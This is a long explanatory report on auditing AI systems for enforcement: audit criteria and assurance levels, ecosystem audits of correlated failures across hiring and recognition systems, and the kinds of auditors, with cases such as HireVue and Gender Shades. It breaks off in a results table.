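# Auditing AI Systems as a Means of Enforcement: What Audits Across an Ecosystem Can Verify and Where They Fall Short

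## What is an AI audit, and how can it help enforce a rule?

An AI audit assesses a named AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against a stated criterion. People separate from the team that built the system carry out the audit so that someone can hold the auditee (the company or public body under examination) to account. Lawmakers have started to rely on audits. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024, *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*). A New York City law allows employers to use AI in hiring and promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the system for bias within the past year (Mökander, 2023, *Auditing of AI*).

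The definition above is close to the one Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) used in *AI auditing* to select 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022. They counted a company's own employees as auditors if their work was separate from the engineering, and they excluded papers that studied fairness in the abstract, with no real target and nobody accountable for the result. Many people use the word "audit" more loosely. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, complained that any empirical study of an algorithm could pass for an audit. The research also still looks immature. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the studies cited an established standard or certification, and that more than 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals.

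### The parts of an audit

In a hypothetical case, a lender uses a tool that scores loan applicants, and a law forbids any such tool whose approval rate for one ethnic group is less than four fifths of the rate for the group it approves most often. An auditor reviews last year's decisions and finds that the tool approved 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.70, so the auditor reports to the banking regulator that the tool fails. Here the target is the tool, the criterion is the four-fifths limit, the evidence is the year's decisions, the conclusion is "fails" and the audience is the regulator.

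Deciding what to audit is hard. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, point out that an auditor might examine the data, the model, the testing procedures or the developer's management system. The results can also depend on the product's settings. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face recognition product on members of Congress, it wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon objected that the group had used a confidence threshold of 80%, while the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The group replied that 80% was the default. Vecchione and colleagues, who recount the dispute, think audits are most useful when they test actual conditions of use. That seems right for enforcement, because the people whom the police stop are affected by the settings the police actually use.

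The criterion can be legal, ethical or technical, but it has to be definite. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for accountants and others who check companies' statements. Under its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), "vague descriptions of expectations" do not count as criteria, and different practitioners applying the same criterion should get reasonably consistent results. A rule that only required a system to be "fair" would not qualify. Faveri and colleagues ask whether a system should pass at 50%, 80% or 81%, and for many AI risks nobody has agreed on a threshold.

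The IAASB ranks evidence that auditors observe directly above what they learn by asking, and warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. How much an auditor can observe depends on the access the auditee grants. The IAASB's standard also allows the auditee to be one of the report's intended readers but never the only one, which is important for enforcement.

Some related activities can contribute to an audit but are not audits themselves. A benchmark test runs a system through a fixed set of tasks and produces a score. The score becomes audit evidence once someone has set the required score and specified whom the requirement is meant to benefit. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to make it fail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of several methods, including document review and staff interviews. A successful attack proves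 that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is little evidence that none does. An impact assessment forecasts the harm a system might do, and the organisation or its contractors usually write it before launch. A certificate is a document declaring that a target met a criterion, and its worth depends on the examination behind it. The EU's conformity assessment checks that a product meets legal requirements before sale. This is narrower than an AI audit, which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defines in its *Glossary of Terms* as an evaluation of "performance and/or process against transparent criteria".

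### Housing tests and company accounts

AI auditing grew out of two main traditions with different purposes. The older American audit studies came out of activism. Vecchione and colleagues write that in the 1940s and 1950s, civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination that no statute yet prohibited, hoping the facts would persuade people to change.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) used the method nationwide in 1977. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (Wienk, Reid et al., 1979) describes how about 300 white and 300 Black testers inquired about advertised homes in 40 metropolitan areas. The organisers matched the white and Black tester in each pair on sex, age, general appearance, income and family size. Both testers asked the same agent for the same housing, then filled in a standard form separately. They could not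 compare notes until the audits in their area were over. Across 3,264 audits, the index of housing availability showed discrimination of 27% in rentals and 15% in sales. If 27% of rental agents discriminate, a Black renter who visits four of them has a 72% chance of meeting at least one who does (1 − 0.73⁴).

Some differences between two visits are due to chance, so the analysts also counted how often the Black tester was favored. Agents volunteered more apartments to the white tester in 42% of rental audits and to the Black tester in 18%, a net difference of 24 percentage points. HUD's 2014 retrospective, *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies*, notes that net figures filter out random differences but can understate discrimination.

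This tradition gave AI auditing a way to show unequal treatment from outside, without the decision-maker's files or permission. Researchers later used résumés instead of human testers. In a well-known study that Mökander describes, otherwise similar résumés drew 50% more callbacks under white-sounding names than under Black-sounding ones. Auditors now test online platforms in much the same way, using programs that impersonate users.

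The housing studies also show the limits of such evidence. Fair housing groups had used paired tests since the 1960s to investigate individual complaints, for which a flexible test of one landlord is enough. A claim about a whole market needs a proper sample, and the 1977 survey had one only for the nation and its regions. In one metropolitan area the measured rate was 30%, but the true rate could have been anywhere from 3% to 57%, a range too wide to support an accusation against anyone in particular. Tests of this kind also cover only one stage of a longer process. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 hiring studies, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer.

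The institutions that support auditing developed in finance. Mökander dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Shareholders needed a check on the managers who ran their companies, and professional bodies that certified independent auditors soon followed. Supervision of the auditors came much later. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) explains that American regulators can fine auditors or bar them from the industry for breaking independence rules. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires the lead audit partner to rotate, and it created a board to oversee the firms that audit public companies.

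The two traditions have conflicting aims. Activist testers try to expose wrongs. Mökander cites the accounting scholar Michael Power's view that professional auditors perform a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. A lender that commissions an audit probably wants that comfort.

### Who audits, and what to call them

An internal auditor works for the auditee but outside the team that built the system. In finance, internal auditors typically have unrestricted access to the organisation's records and staff, according to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). A contracted auditor is an outside organisation working under an agreement with the auditee, which usually pays for the audit. An unaffiliated auditor is a researcher, journalist or campaign group with no contract. Such auditors can choose what to audit, but they are often short of access and exposed to retaliation.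 Regulators can also inspect systems and have legal powers that the others lack, though Hartmann and colleagues doubt regulators' independence when the system belongs to the state.

Other writers use different names, and the differences are large enough to mislead:

| Auditor | Birhane and colleagues | Hartmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of the auditee | internal | first-party |
| Outside firm under contract | internal | second-party |
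| Researcher, journalist or campaign group without a contract | external | third-party |

The Digital Services Act calls the auditors that platforms hire "independent", but Birhane and colleagues use the same auditors as their example of internal ones. Brundage and colleagues call an outside firm "third-party" even when it works under terms agreed with the developer. Readers can therefore learn very little from a claim that an independent third party audited a system unless they know who chose the auditor and who paid.

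### Checking a process or checking an outcome

A process audit of the invented lender could check whether its staff test the tool for bias every quarter, whether a senior manager signs off on changes, and what happens to complaints. An outcome audit would count approvals by ethnic group. Mökander calls these process-oriented and technology-oriented audits, and wants auditors to combine them.

A company can pass a process audit and fail an outcome audit, or the reverse. A lender with flawless paperwork may still use a tool with a ratio of 0.70, while another with no procedures may score 0.95, at least until the next software update. An outcome audit can often proceed without the company's cooperation, but it may not reveal what caused a disparity. A process audit can trace the cause, for instance to unrepresentative training data, but it can also become a box-ticking exercise. Outcome audits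 also vary in scope. An ecosystem audit looks beyond a single product's outputs to several systems together, or to the people and institutions around them.

The term "audit" can also cause confusion because its meaning varies. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for checks on the technology and "assurance" for checks on both the technology and the process. Accountants also treat audits as a subset of assurance, but by "audit" they mean an audit of financial statements.

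### How sure is the auditor?

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes reasonable assurance, the level used in audits of company accounts, as high but not absolute. Limited assurance is "substantially lower" because the practitioner does less work.

The wording of the conclusion shows the level of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the lender's auditor would write that, in the auditor's opinion, the tool met the four-fifths limit in all material respects last year. With limited assurance, the auditor would write only that nothing had come to light to suggest otherwise, which an auditor could honestly write after examining rather little. Neither conclusion covers next year, because under the IAASB standard a conclusion about a process ordinarily stops at the end of the period examined.

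Brundage and colleagues apply the idea to AI developers, with four levels of assurance. Their sample conclusion for the lowest level, that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability, has the same negative form. They concede that work at this level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. The auditor can find glaring faults but takes most of the company's statements on trust and would miss deliberate concealment.

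### From a duty to a consequence

An audit cannot enforce a rule by itself. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* describes accountability as a chain in which information supports independent evaluation, and evaluation feeds into consequences such as liability and regulation. For a single rule, the chain can be divided into five links: a duty, an audit, a finding, someone with power who receives the finding, and a consequence. When all five are in place, the law sets the four-fifths limit, the auditor examines the lender's tool, the report gives the ratio as 0.70, the banking regulator reads it, and the regulator orders the lender to withdraw the tool and reconsider the applicants it turned down.

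Suppose instead that the law had required only that credit scoring be "responsible". The auditor would still measure 0.70, but the lender could answer that its own policy tolerates anything above 0.65, and nothing in the law would contradict that.

Even if the law is precise, the auditor might test the vendor's standard version of the tool, where the ratio is 0.91, although the lender has since raised the cut-off score. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. The auditor calculates the ratio correctly, but for a version of the tool that the lender doesn't use on applicants.

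The finding can mislead even when the auditor examines the right tool. If the auditor pools all minority applicants into one group, a higher approval rate among some of them may lift the combined ratio to 0.84, and the auditor will report a pass even though the ratio for Black applicants is still 0.70. In all three versions, the lender gets a report it can show to customers. That may leave customers worse off than no audit would, because it gives them a reason to stop asking questions.

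A correct and damning report can also lead to no action. If a confidentiality clause in the contract restricts the report to the lender's compliance department, the regulator never learns of the 0.70 figure. Publishing the report would help somewhat, because a rejected applicant might take the figure to a court or a newspaper, though the applicant cannot order the lender to do anything.

Enforcement can also fail at the last step, when the regulator has the report but can only request an explanation or impose a fine smaller than what the tool saves the lender in a week. The lender can then pay the fine and keep using the tool. Failures at or near this step are common. Birhane and colleagues found that only some AI audits lead to the accountability they aim for, and that results such as product recalls, redesigns or bans are fairly rare.

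## What does an audit of an ecosystem examine that a product audit misses?

A product audit can show that one lender's scoring tool treats ethnic groups alike. Finding out whether every other lender in town turns down the same people requires an ecosystem audit, because the answer depends on tools the product audit didn't examine. Researchers use "ecosystem audit" and similar terms for three kinds of work that have little in common beyond their breadth.

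### Communities, joint outcomes and shared components

Birhane and colleagues reserve the term "ecosystem audit" for studies of the communities and institutions around an AI system. Only about 15 of the 341 studies they collected qualified. Their main example comes from child welfare, where agencies use algorithms to estimate the risk to a child. Brown and colleagues held workshops with front-line service providers and with families affected by such algorithms. A product audit would compare the algorithm's predictions with what later happened to the children. A workshop could reveal problems that never appear in the algorithm's data, such as caseworkers feeling unable to overrule a score.

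Ecosystem auditors rely heavily on interviews, surveys and ethnography, which Birhane and colleagues note are less precise than the methods of a narrower audit. The results are often demands for new policy or legislation, and are probably more useful for deciding what a law should require than for proving that a particular agency broke it.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) measure joint outcomes by taking all the systems a person might encounter and counting how many are wrong about that person.

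Other auditors start from one component, such as a dataset or a base model (a large general-purpose model that other firms adapt), and follow it through the products built on it. This is useful because a flaw in the component may reappear in hundreds of products that nobody has time to examine separately. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) noted that users had downloaded a single language model, BERT, 24 million times in the previous month. Birhane and colleagues mention an audit of the commercial product Proctorio in which the auditors tested OpenCV, the open-source software underneath it. But a vendor may have modified the component or added its own checks, so a fault in the component is a good reason to test the product but doesn't prove that the product has the same fault.

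An "audit ecosystem", such as the one Hartmann and colleagues propose for the EU, is the whole set of auditors, regulators, standards and access rules through which people conduct and use audits. It is different from an ecosystem that is being audited.

### Counting the people whom every system fails

A systemic failure occurs when every system a person encounters makes a mistake about that person. Toups and colleagues record outcomes in a table with one row per person and one column per system, and mark each mistake with a 1. A product auditor adds up a single column to count one system's mistakes, but an auditor looking for systemic failures has to find the rows with a 1 in every column.

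Each person's results across all the systems matter because the harm isn't proportional to the number of systems that fail them. If one phone assistant can't understand someone's voice, they can buy another brand, but if no assistant understands them, they can't use the technology at all. Similarly, the difference between no job offers and one is much bigger than the difference between one and two.

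A raw count of systemic failures is hard to interpret, though. Three bad systems will often fail the same person by pure chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore proposed in 2022 to divide the observed rate by the rate that chance would produce:

H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) ÷ (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)

Here f₁ is the failure rate of the first system, f₂ that of the second, and so on. The product of these rates is how often all the systems would fail the same person if they failed independently. A value of 1 means they all fail the same person exactly as often as independence predicts, and a value above 1 means they do so more often.

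Suppose three employers each use a different hiring tool, and 1,000 qualified applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to all three. Each tool wrongly rejects 20% of the qualified applicants in each group. If the tools' errors were independent, 0.8% of the applicants in each group would be rejected by all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). In this example, the actual figures are 1% for group A and 10% for group B.

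| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections by each tool | 200 | 200 |
| People whom all three should reject, under independence | 8 | 8 |
| People whom all three do reject | 10 | 100 |
| Homogenisation measure H | 1.25 | 12.5 |

Each tool passes its own parity test. It accepts 80% of qualified applicants in both groups, so its impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group) is 1.0. Yet qualified members of B are ten times as likely as those of A to be rejected by all three tools. Both groups receive 600 wrongful rejections in total, but in B half of them go to the same 100 people. An auditor of a single tool could not discover this, even with complete access to its code and data, because that tool's figures are identical for both groups.

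### What happened when researchers looked

Toups and colleagues applied this method to HAPI, a database of predictions that commercial AI services made between 2020 and 2022. It covers three tasks: judging whether a text review is positive or negative, recognising facial emotions in images, and recognising spoken commands. The researchers compared three commercial systems for each task, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, across eleven datasets. In every dataset, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

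The error rates for four of the datasets are below, along with the expected rates and ratios that follow from them:

| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | Expected joint failure | Observed joint failure | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 |
| FER+ (faces) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4.1 |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
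| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 |

The last row shows why H needs to be reported alongside the raw rate of joint failure. The ratio of 260 describes joint failures on only 1% of the recordings. On DIGIT the ratio is only 4.9, yet all three systems fail together on more than one recording in eight. H also has a ceiling that depends on accuracy. On DIGIT it can't exceed about 8, because joint failures can't be more common than the best system's failures, which occur on 21.7% of recordings.

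The raw rates also show that switching systems often doesn't help. In these four datasets, the other two systems both failed on between 42% and 59% of the items that the most accurate system got wrong. These items are recordings, photographs and reviews, so the results apply to people only by analogy.

A system can become more accurate without reducing systemic failures, the inputs that every system gets wrong. Toups and colleagues looked at every case in which a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. In one, Amazon's text service cut its error rate on the 12,000 Chinese reviews in WAIMAI by 2.5 points between 2020 and 2021. It corrected its mistakes on 78 reviews that Google's and Baidu's services had also failed, but it made new mistakes on 78 others that both were already failing, so the number of systemic failures did not change. Almost two thirds of the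 reviews it newly got right were ones that both other services already had right.

The same pattern held elsewhere. When a system improved, items that both other systems failed made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected, but on average only 10% of those it did correct. An auditor who examined Amazon's service in both years would have correctly reported progress, even though there were still reviews that every system misclassified.

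The comparison with physicians used 656 photographs of skin lesions, each with a biopsy result. Two well-known models and two board-certified dermatologists had judged whether each lesion was malignant. The two models misjudged the same lesions more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The two dermatologists did too, and their errors overlapped more than the models' did.

For the darkest skin, the two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their failures were independent, and for the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The two dermatologists showed no significant difference. Earlier research had found that both models and dermatologists were least accurate on dark skin. A hospital that knew only this might buy a second model as a backup, but the joint figures suggest that the backup would work worst for the patients who need it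 most. Two models and two dermatologists are too few to generalise much from.

### Language models and real job applicants

A market with many vendors may still have this problem, because models from different vendors can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Employers will presumably want the more accurate models, so the models they use would tend to share more errors.

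Kim and colleagues had 20 models score real résumés against real job descriptions, and simulated markets in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people independently, the figure would have been about 0.3%. But all the firms in each market were filling the same job, so some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for it.

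In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records covering 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers from pymetrics, a vendor whose models score applicants on online games. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. Among those who applied to ten, they rejected 4% for all ten. A rough calculation from the average rejection rate of 41.8% suggests that independent decisions would have produced about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' own baseline, which uses the rejection rates of the actual positions, is also significantly lower than the observed rates.

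For comparison, they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. This comparison is the best evidence so far that a shared vendor makes a difference, though the two datasets aren't alike. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs, and slightly different résumés had to be treated as one applicant. Pymetrics also reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so a poor result counts with every employer using Pymetrics to which that person applies during that time.

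In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a serious argument that firms' use of a shared algorithm matters less than it seems. They point out that the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. When all firms rank people identically, the first takes the top candidate, the second takes the runner-up, and so on, so rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by all. They add that a single shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect, because the outcomes follow directly from one ranking.

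Kim and colleagues found some support for this side of the argument. When they limited each simulated firm to one hire, applicants hired under a single shared model got jobs they liked better. People who could send only a few applications were also at less of a disadvantage. Under a shared model, sending thirty applications instead of one about doubled an applicant's chance of getting a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms ranked applicants at random.

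The fixed-jobs argument seems correct, so an auditor shouldn't present a count of systemic rejections as a count of people put out of work. The argument is weaker outside hiring. The supply of correct diagnoses isn't fixed, so when two models miss the same cancer, no other patient gains. Even within hiring, the argument is mostly about how many people are left out, rather than who they are. In the three-tool example, the complaint is that most of those left out belong to group B. Hedden and Raghavan reply that shared algorithms may raise or lower the risk to a particular group, depending on what one assumes about the algorithms, which seems a good reason to measure that risk.

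### Hard cases or shared components?

The systems may fail together because some cases are hard. Any speech recogniser will fail on a mumbled recording, and a common supplier would not be to blame for that.

Some résumés are harder to judge than others, and this alone could produce the figures for group B. Suppose a quarter of the group's qualified applicants have unusual résumés, and each tool wrongly rejects 74% of these applicants but only 2% of the rest. Each tool's overall rate is still 20%. Even if the tools have no component in common and make independent mistakes within each type of résumé, about 10% of the group's qualified applicants will be rejected by all three.

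Toups and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways, with mixed results. The results for skin images support it. On the 356 images that both dermatologists judged correctly, the two models failed together no more often than they would if their errors were independent. The excess joint failures came from images that at least one dermatologist had got wrong. The results for photographs of faces, each labelled by ten people, count against it. The systems failed together more often on ambiguous faces, but even on faces whose emotion all ten people agreed about, they failed together more often than independence predicts.

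Toups and colleagues also calculated how much the items would have to differ in difficulty to explain the commercial results. Roughly a quarter of the items would need failure rates about 3.5 times the average, and they would have to be the same items for all three systems. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why systems from competing companies would fail on the same items. Similar training data could be the reason, but the researchers couldn't check because the companies disclose very little about how they built their systems.

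A controlled experiment can separate the two explanations better. In their 2022 paper, Bommasani and colleagues used American census records to train models that predicted whether a person had a job, a low income or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Models with shared training data generally failed the same individuals more often than models with separate data, although the error rates were nearly identical. The difficulty of individual cases can't easily account for this, because only the training data differed. In some runs, however, the effect disappeared or reversed.

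Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues found that image classifiers built on a common base model, CLIP, failed together less than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what they expected. They suspect that CLIP's much larger training set kept the classifiers built on it from learning the quirks of one small dataset. Joint failures were more common when developers left the base model frozen than when they retrained it. An auditor who traces three products to the same base model therefore has reason to measure their joint failures, but can't assume that all three will fail the same people.

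The most useful test for hiring comes from Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*. They asked ten language models to choose between pairs of invented job candidates, varying only the name and graduation date on one of the two profiles. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. They tested each model before and after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave well.

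Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the rise appears to come from agreement about qualifications, as the models got better at spotting the stronger candidate. This fits the hard-cases explanation, and an employer would call it an improvement. But the exclusion rate also varied between demographic groups, from 12.2% to 21.7%, which qualifications can't explain because every group had the same ones. Age was the main factor, with the models excluding 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. The models were fairly small and the profiles were much thinner than real résumés, so the percentages themselves may not carry over to real hiring.

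Both explanations are therefore partly true, to degrees that vary by case. The cause makes no difference to a qualified applicant whom everyone rejects, but it does affect the remedy. If the tools share a flawed dataset, vendors can replace it or employers can use a wider range of tools. If each tool mis-scores unusual résumés for a different reason, switching vendors would help little, and having a person read those résumés would help more.

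### What the auditor would need

An ecosystem audit first requires matched data, meaning records that show how different firms treated the same person. An employer has records only of its own decisions. Pymetrics could supply matched data only because it served many employers and gave every applicant a single ID. It did so voluntarily, under an agreement that barred it from editing or vetoing the research. The researchers worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

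Auditors can avoid the problem by sending identical test cases to every system, as Kim and colleagues did with their résumés. This requires only black-box access (the ability to send inputs and see outputs) and no private records from employers. But the results describe only the test cases, and a regulator will want to know about real applicants.

Where privacy rules prevent auditors from linking individuals across systems, Bommasani and colleagues suggested in 2022 that they compare groups instead. Auditors would multiply the systems' failure rates for each group and see whether some groups fare worse than others. This method would find nothing in the three-tool example, which is the kind of case that makes an ecosystem audit worthwhile. Each tool fails 20% of A and 20% of B, so the product is 0.8% for both groups and the measure equals exactly 1.

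An auditor who measures how often people are rejected by every system also has to decide which systems to count. When the pymetrics researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52. No one was rejected by all the models, but nobody applies for 495 jobs either. The researchers also simulated people who applied more widely, but only to jobs that shared applicants with those they had actually sought. It took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent. A company facing an unwelcome finding will surely argue that the auditor defined the market too narrowly.

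Auditors also need to know which decisions were correct. A biopsy shows whether a lesion was malignant, but pymetrics had no comparable evidence about its applicants, some of whom may have been unsuitable for every job they sought. The study therefore counts rejections without showing which were mistakes.

Finally, the auditor needs an authority whose powers reach across firms. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, collects aggregate workforce statistics every year from companies with at least 100 employees, but these can't show whether five companies rejected the same woman. In the pymetrics study, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that agencies explore using their investigative powers to obtain vendors' central databases. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standardised bias audits that measure how closely different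 firms' decisions agree.

### Who is responsible for a joint result?

Even if a regulator obtained all of this and confirmed the figures for group B, it would have nobody to act against, because each employer could show that its own tool treats the two groups identically. The test for adverse impact in American guidance is based on one employer's selection rates for one job, and all three employers pass that test. Toups and colleagues observe that no single decision-maker is responsible for systemic failures, and that often none can even see them. Enforcement first requires a duty that applies to someone, which is missing here, and a more rigorous audit can't supply it.

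Responsibility is spread just as widely along the supply chain. The compiler of a dataset may not know who trained a model on it. The base model's developer could correct a flaw for everyone but may never learn that a hiring vendor relies on the model. The vendor sees results only for its own clients. The employer makes the decision that hurts the applicant and usually knows the least about how the tool works.

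Lawmakers could fairly easily place a duty on a vendor that serves a large part of a market, because that vendor has the records to measure the combined result across its clients and the power to change it. Pymetrics used 42 of its models for more than one employer, so an applicant to two employers that shared a model would have received the same score from both. A law could require such a vendor to report how many applicants it rejects across all its clients. The report would not cover errors that competing vendors share, which the results of Kim and colleagues suggest are common.

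Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have suggested the more drastic step of making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. That would at least create a duty that someone could break. But three vendors with a third of the market each would comply, and the three tools in the example could still be used as before.

Toups and colleagues call for a means of redress for people whom every system fails, which may be the more practical route. Any one of the three employers could end the exclusion of the 100 people in group B by accepting them, but none can tell which of its 200 wrongly rejected applicants they are. A regulator with matched records could identify them, and the law could require each employer to have a person review any application the regulator flags. Each employer would then have its own duty, even though the exclusion results from the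 decisions of all three, and an ordinary auditor could check whether it had carried out its reviews.

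## Who carries out audits, and whose findings have led to change?

The invented lender's own staff, a firm the lender hires, a newspaper and the banking regulator could each audit the scoring tool. They would differ in what evidence they see, why they look and how they can make the lender respond.

| Auditor | What they can see | What they usually want | What they can bring about |
|---|---|---|---|
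| Internal auditor | Almost everything, including unreleased versions | A sound product and no legal trouble for their employer | Redesign, delay or cancellation, if managers agree |
| Contracted auditor | Whatever the contract or the law provides for | A satisfied client and a good professional name | Recommendations, which the client may keep private unless a law says otherwise |
| Unaffiliated auditor | Mostly the outputs of released products | Less harm to the people affected, a news story or an academic paper | Publicity, lawsuits and complaints to regulators |
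| Regulator | Whatever the law entitles it to demand | Compliance with the law | Fines and orders to stop, if it has those powers |

Organisations of the same type can play very different roles. Birhane and colleagues describe law firms that work on opposite sides. Luminos.Law sells compliance advice to companies and markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential", while Foxglove, a non-profit, brings cases for people such as content moderators and warehouse workers. Government bodies also differ in their powers. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can fine companies for misusing personal data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software and writes guidelines, but cannot enforce them.

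The audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, shows how little a contracted audit may cover. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA and set the scope itself. According to *Outsider Oversight*, ORCAA reviewed the documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. HireVue later stopped using facial analysis, but Birhane and colleagues note that it did so only after a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

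### Stopping a product before release

Internal auditors can intervene before anyone uses a product, which outsiders rarely can. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by a researcher at the non-profit Partnership on AI and eight Google employees, sets out a five-stage procedure for such audits. It illustrates the procedure with an imaginary consultancy whose AI principles are transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. One client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles, and another wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

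The auditors scope the project before they examine the system. The product team gives them its requirements document and a statement of the principles it means to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which covers who might be harmed and how badly. A faulty photo booth would annoy or exclude some customers, while a faulty screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family.

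In the next stage, mapping, the auditors record who built which part, draw up an overview of the system, read the files on earlier versions and interview the engineers. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. For the photo booth, the list includes failures that could affect customers with autism and people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is unusual.

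In the third stage, artifact collection, the auditors work through a checklist of the documents that the engineers should have produced. The two most important are the model card, which states what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people, and the datasheet, which describes how a dataset was collected and what is in it. If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or make the team write it. In the photo booth example, the datasheet shows that 78% of the faces used to train the smile detector belong to people aged 45 or younger.

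Most of the testing starts only then. The auditors try to provoke the failures on their list, for instance by giving the screening tool invented family profiles and varying details that tend to correlate with race or income. They enter the results in a risk chart that combines each failure's likelihood and severity.

In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a repair plan with the engineers. They gather all the paperwork into a design history file, a practice borrowed from medical device makers, and write a summary report. The photo booth can go ahead once the engineers retrain the detector on more varied faces and customers have to opt in. The child abuse tool may stall or be dropped.

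Both clients are invented, so the examples show what the procedure allows but give no evidence of what it has achieved. The procedure also measures a product against the company's own principles. It leaves others to decide how close error rates must be across groups, so a manager who dislikes a finding can call the gap acceptable.

Managers can also override or silence the people who raise concerns. *Outsider Oversight* reports that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later turned out to be central to its product plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Internal audits can probably prevent more harm than any other kind if managers want to know the results, but very little otherwise.

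### Gender Shades

The best-known audit by outsiders relied only on purchased access and publicity. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They had noticed that two standard sets of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people (80% in one and 86% in the other), so software could score well on them while failing on darker faces. They built a more balanced set from photographs of members of parliament in six countries, and in May 2017 they used it to test products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++, with the same access as any other developer.

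The products made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but IBM's and Face++'s were wrong about a third of the time on darker-skinned women, and Microsoft's was wrong about a fifth of the time.

The researchers then followed a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually warn the manufacturer before telling the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent all three companies the paper with the company names left out. The *New York Times* covered the study on 9 February 2018, and two weeks later the researchers presented it at a conference with the names included. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Face++ 190.

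In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the new versions. They added two companies that the first audit had not covered: Amazon, whose face recognition the police were using, and Kairos, a small firm whose chief executive had responded publicly to the first study. The error rates were as follows:

| Company | In the first audit? | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
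|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |
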